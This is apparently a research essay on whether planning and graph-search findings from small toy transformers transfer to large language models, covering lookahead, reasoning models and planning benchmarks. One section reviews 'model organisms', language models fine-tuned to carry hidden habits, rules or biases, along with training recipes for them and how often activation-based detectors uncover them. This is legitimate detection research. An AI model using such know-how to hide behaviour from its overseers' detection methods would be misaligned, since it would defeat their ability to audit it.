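The designer of a toy task removes shortcuts so that the intended strategy is the best way to lower the loss. Ordinary text contains many shortcuts. Suppose one word in 100 depends on a later word. If nearby words are enough to predict 90% of these cases and the topic of the passage is enough for another 8%, looking ahead would help with only one word in 5,000. A model might still learn to look ahead for that word, alongside many simpler rules. The small myopia gap in GPT-2 is consistent with this, as is the finding that only a modest share of the influence on the choice of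 "a" or "an" passes through features for the coming noun.

A large model may use a strategy on some inputs and not others, or use it together with rules that give the same answer, so asking whether the model uses the strategy is usually too simple.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* shows how much the training data matters. The researchers trained networks of the same design on two kinds of data, sentences from an artificial grammar and paths through graphs. For each example, they compressed the network's activity before the answer into one of a limited set of codes, and did the same for the final activations at each token of the answer. They then measured how much the first code revealed about each later code.

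In the grammar networks, early activity held about a fifth as much information about the token ten places ahead as about the next token. On short paths, with two nodes between the start and the goal, early activity held more information about the second node than about the first. The second node is next to the goal, so a network that works backwards would find it first.

Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy. When a network wrote one correct path, its early activity held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy if the paths had four nodes, and 1.45 times as much if they had six. So the networks kept some information about the correct path they didn't write.

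The researchers scaled each set of measurements to its own maximum, so we can compare how quickly information declines in the two tasks, but not how much there is. In their main experiment on ordinary text, they instead measured which earlier activity was most informative about the next token. In an eight-layer network, this was mostly activity in the last layers and at the most recent 16 tokens. We can't infer from this how far ahead the network prepares, or whether ordinary text is more like the grammar or the graphs in this respect.

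### The case for transfer

Researchers who expect toy results to carry over argue that small and large transformers share an architecture and a training method, so they may well learn the same mechanisms. The induction step, for example, appeared in reversed form in networks trained on both path-stars and trees. Saparov and colleagues suggest that path merging could also serve general reasoning if the model stored, at each fact, the set of facts that follow from it. A toy task also provides unlimited examples with known answers, which ordinary text can't.

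The best evidence for transfer comes from Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*. Experiments on synthetic tasks, using models with fewer than 100 million parameters, had suggested that transformers would benefit from Canon layers, which mix each token's activations with those of the three tokens before it. Linear models replace attention with a running summary of the text, and the experiments also suggested that, with Canon layers, a simple kind of linear model would match more elaborate ones. Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens of web text, and both predictions held. At 8 billion parameters, transformers with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens than those without to reach the same score on a test of general knowledge.

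Most of these differences had not shown up in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic experiments. The toy tasks were therefore more informative for comparing architectures than a fairly large realistic training run. But they predicted which architectures learn well, while this section is about which strategies models learn.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that strategies carry over to naturally trained models. Allen-Zhu gave the models three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's year without letting them write intermediate steps. Guessing among the three years is right 33% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50% of the time, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. No other model reliably beat guessing. Yet models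 with fewer than 100 million parameters had already differed in this kind of reasoning on the synthetic tasks, so some of them must have learned it to a degree. Small networks can therefore learn to combine two facts if the data is suitable, even though a network 80 times as large hardly learns this from a trillion tokens of web text.

### The case against

Star graphs make attractive toy tasks because they have no useful local cues, but that also makes them unlike most problems. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured lookahead in large real-world graphs, including encyclopaedic facts and academic citations, and found that most pairs of nodes require little of it. In this respect, natural data resembles the naive random graphs more than the balanced ones, so a model trained on it may not need to learn a method that handles long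 lookaheads.

Researchers also often build toy networks to be easy to interpret. Saparov and colleagues made theirs easier to analyse by giving every node label its own coordinate in the input and keeping labels separate from positions. Few methods developed on such networks would scale without changes. In Saparov and colleagues' analysis, the number of forward passes grows with the number of layers times the square of the input length. That product is about 98,000 for their networks and 8 billion for an 80-layer model with a 10,000-token input.

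A language model's main training also computes the loss on every token, while the experiment on triangle symmetries computed it only on the answer. This objection is strongest against claims about which strategies training finds, and it doesn't affect claims about what an architecture can do.

### Graph search in a single forward pass

We can now check what Saparov and colleagues predicted, which was that increasing scale would not teach models to search robustly under standard training, though they allowed that much larger models might learn to do so.

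*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested whether models could name the first node on the path to a goal several steps away in a star graph, without writing anything before the answer. The table uses a generous standard: a model counts as reaching a distance if it does detectably better than guessing for at least one number of arms.

| Model | How it learned the task | Steps reached |
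|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer's result agrees more closely with the original failure on path-star graphs than it seems to. The shortest arms in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments had five nodes including the start, or four steps, and the small transformer also failed at four steps.

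Xu and colleagues trained each model on a single distance, so it never saw easier versions of the problem. Models fine-tuned directly on distances of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some models trained on shorter distances still beat guessing at up to eight steps, so they could carry out a longer computation than they could learn directly.

The fine-tuned models' mistakes also suggest that they traced the path back from the goal. On arms longer than those in training, they often named a later node on the correct arm, as a model would if it ran out of steps while tracing back. For one model with 7 billion parameters, 95% of errors were of this kind. This is some of the better evidence that a mechanism from toy networks also appears in large pretrained models, though these models had been fine-tuned on the toy task.

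Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer network on a balanced mix of distances, and it was 97% accurate at 20 steps, far beyond GPT-5.4. This shows that a transformer can learn to do this search in one pass, yet the large models did only a little of it. The fairest test of the prediction would be to fine-tune a large model on mixed distances, which Xu and colleagues did not do. They ran their experiments in early 2026, and newer models may handle longer distances.

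### Search and planning with written reasoning

The limit is much higher when a model can write out its steps. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path back from the goal, and after only 20 training updates the models solved graphs with 20 steps, the most they tried. They also taught the small transformer to write the steps and then gradually removed them, after which it could manage six steps in a single pass on graphs with two arms.

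Rameshkumar, Saparov and colleagues tested models that write long reasoning before they answer. The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini fell sharply at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, and at shorter lookaheads on graphs with more branches. A lookahead of 100 requires at least 201 nodes, about five times as many as in the earlier experiments with small networks. OpenAI's larger o3 was right only 10% of the time on the hardest two-branch graphs tested, and never on those with more branches.

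These models seem to fail more at finding edges than at organising the search. The researchers read 20 cases in which R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path, and in 15 of them it had overlooked an edge it needed. Accuracy also fell on long chains with no branches, but was nearly perfect when the prompt listed the chain's edges in order.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new planning problems of eight kinds, including Sokoban and stacking blocks, and checked every plan with a program. They later added models from 2026. They also replaced all the names in the problems with random strings to see how much the models relied on familiar words.

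| Problems solved | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best planning program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal names, of 360 | 0 | 20 | 205 | 245 | 234 |
| Random strings, of 360 | 0 | 0 | 152 | 231 | 234 |
| Sokoban with normal names, of 45 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 22 |

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 improved so much because OpenAI trained it for problems that need reasoning. They didn't test the same model with its reasoning switched off, so the table doesn't isolate what the written reasoning contributes.

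Solving a planning problem doesn't prove that a model searched, either. In the block problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, which requires no search. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini models run something like a depth-first search in their written reasoning on such problems, using the text as working memory. Gemini may search on some problems and use the fixed recipe on others. Computational difficulty still matters. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) found that reasoning models generally became less accurate as graph tasks became harder to compute. QwQ-32B, for example, was almost perfect at finding the largest number of edges at any node but much worse on some of the hardest problems.

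The prediction by Saparov and colleagues has held up so far for a single forward pass, but their pessimism about written reasoning has not held up well. Their small networks had trouble learning to write out a search on graphs of a few dozen nodes, while reasoning models can search graphs of a couple of hundred. This doesn't strictly refute their prediction, because they expected failure under standard training and thought other methods might be needed. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct final answers, which is arguably one of those other methods.

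### The prediction about stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan's prediction is harder to judge. They imagined training a model on novels that present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. A novelist has to work out the backstory before writing the conflict. A model trained with teacher forcing can learn to write the resolution from the conflict and backstory already in the text, much as it looks up the next node on a path. They conjectured that it would then fail to learn how the parts depend on each other, and would write arbitrary conflicts with contrived endings. They acknowledged that this would be difficult to test.

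The planning results above don't test it, because those problems have goals that a program can check. Good stories from current models wouldn't settle it either. A model that writes an outline first can look back at the backstory in that outline when it writes the conflict, instead of planning ahead.

There are reasons to doubt the strongest version of the conjecture. Language models trained mainly on next-token prediction sometimes choose a rhyme or a noun before the words that lead up to it. Easier examples also helped small networks learn path-stars despite teacher forcing. Fiction presumably contains short dependencies as well as long ones, so a model may be able to learn the short ones first. But a plan for one line of verse covers far less than a plan for a novel, and this evidence is of little use in predicting how good the stories would be.

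### Model organisms and the way they are trained

Researchers can also test detection methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. They usually fine-tune an existing language model until it shows an odd behaviour, then check whether a method that reads its activations can identify that behaviour. These models are much closer to commercial systems than a six-layer network is.

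In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two language models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They installed the habits by seven methods, which used example conversations, documents about the habit, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some methods also mixed in unrelated data, and one built the habit into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards.

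They adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often in all its versions. They also trained another 96 models to copy the answers of a model that already had the habit. One of their detection methods was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often the oracle led to the right habit.

| How the model acquired the habit | Habit identified |
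|---|---|
| Direct training, average over methods | 41.1% |
| Preference pairs built into the original training | 10.8% |
| Copying a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Copying a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Copying a model trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

So a researcher could report success or failure for the same detection method by changing how they train the organism. The ranking of training methods also varied with the habit, language model and detection method. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

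Chance seems to explain little of these differences, since changing the order of the training data hardly affected the results. However, this check covered only the cake models, whose habit was hard to detect anyway. The model organisms are also small and their habits benign, so the differences may not be the same size in larger models or for behaviour such as deception.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that some of the variation comes from damage done by the training. Two of the cake organisms showed their habit equally often, at about 71%, but one of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation. They propose judging an organism by three criteria:

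| Criterion | Measurements |
|---|---|
| It has the behaviour | How often the behaviour appears with its trigger, and how rarely without it |
| It keeps its abilities | Scores on a test of knowledge, and ratings of its chat answers |
| Its outputs look natural | Whether a judge can tell its reasoning from the original model's; whether its average change in activations on unrelated text gives the behaviour away |

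If an organism is natural, the judge should do no better than chance, with an accuracy of about 50%. Wang and colleagues applied the criteria to 80 published organisms that had learned hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The organisms kept 86% of the original model's chat score but only 47% of its score for natural reasoning. Retraining them on preference pairs recovered much of the loss.

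Across 19 organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, the logit lens revealed more about the habit in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). This seems to conflict with the finding that models with more realistic habits, whether built-in or copied, were harder to read. Both findings can hold, because a model can have realistic abilities but have acquired its habit in an unrealistic way, or the reverse.

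The relationship between the criteria and detection also doesn't always have the same sign. Wang and colleagues trained new organisms with biases in answering medical questions. Organisms with a racial bias revealed more of it when their medical accuracy was higher, but organisms with a gender bias revealed less when their chat quality was higher. The criteria therefore only correlate with detection, and a researcher wouldn't know in advance whether the correlation would be positive or negative. They are still useful for finding damaged organisms.

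For training, Wang and colleagues recommend preference pairs, advise against adding general chat data, and suggest averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

One organism's age bias was as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too rare at 0.6. Moving the weights towards their original values restored medical accuracy and made the model's reasoning look more natural.

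### From organisms back to toy tasks

A single toy-task network trained in one way is a poor test of a detection method, even if the network does use the strategy. Researchers have made path-star graphs learnable by hiding the answer tokens, adding output heads and varying the distance to the goal. A detector of backward tracing should be tested on accurate networks from all three kinds of training. If it finds tracing in only one kind, either the networks use different methods or the detector depends on how the network was trained. Causal interventions could help decide which.

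Matching the networks' performance is important here too, because a detector may respond to how well a network has learned the task. It is also important to check for side effects, such as worse performance on short sequences in a network trained to compose permutations in order.

Other findings about model organisms don't carry over to toy networks trained from scratch. Many methods for interpreting model organisms compare the model before and after fine-tuning. The average change in its activations can reveal the topic of the new data. A toy network trained from scratch has no earlier competent version to compare with. It is easy to interpret for other reasons, mainly that it does only one thing. Tests of general knowledge and chat quality don't apply to it either.

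Model organisms and toy networks also differ in what their designers know. Szablewski and colleagues know that their model mentions submarines, but they don't know what computation makes it do so. The designer of a toy task with a sound necessity claim knows something about the computation itself. A model organism is therefore better for testing whether a method can discover an unexpected behaviour, while a toy network is better for testing whether it can identify an algorithm.

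### Stronger tests of transfer

One useful experiment would be to train the same network on ordinary text mixed with graph problems, varying the share of graph problems from 100% to 10%, 1% and 0.1%, to find the share at which it starts using shortcuts instead of merging paths. If it still merged paths at 0.1%, we would have more reason to expect path merging in models trained on text that only occasionally requires search. Researchers could run a similar experiment on large models by following Allen-Zhu's advice to add simple two-hop examples early in training.

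In another experiment, researchers could fine-tune a large open model on graphs with mixed distances, without writing out its steps, until it searched about as well as the small networks. They could then test for path merging by editing the model's sets of reachable nodes. Running the same test on the model before fine-tuning would show whether it already used path merging. A negative result on the original model would be much more informative if the test had worked on the fine-tuned model, which is the same size.

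Detection methods also need harder controls than random networks. A researcher could build pairs of large models with equal scores, in which one model uses the strategy and the other uses a known shortcut. The researcher could vary how the pairs are built, then ask colleagues to identify which model uses the strategy.

For stories, a fair comparison would use two models trained on the same fiction, one to predict the next token and one to predict several tokens at once. Both would write without an outline, and readers who didn't know which model wrote each story would judge whether the early events prepare for the ending. If Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture is right, the second model's stories would be more coherent.

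The most direct evidence would come from ordinary inputs. Researchers could delete a representation that seems to carry a plan in thousands of randomly chosen passages and count how often the next words change in the way expected from that plan. They could then compare this count with the result of deleting an equally large random part of the activations. In most studies so far, researchers have chosen prompts where they expected to find the strategy. A random sample would also let them measure how often a model relies on the strategy.
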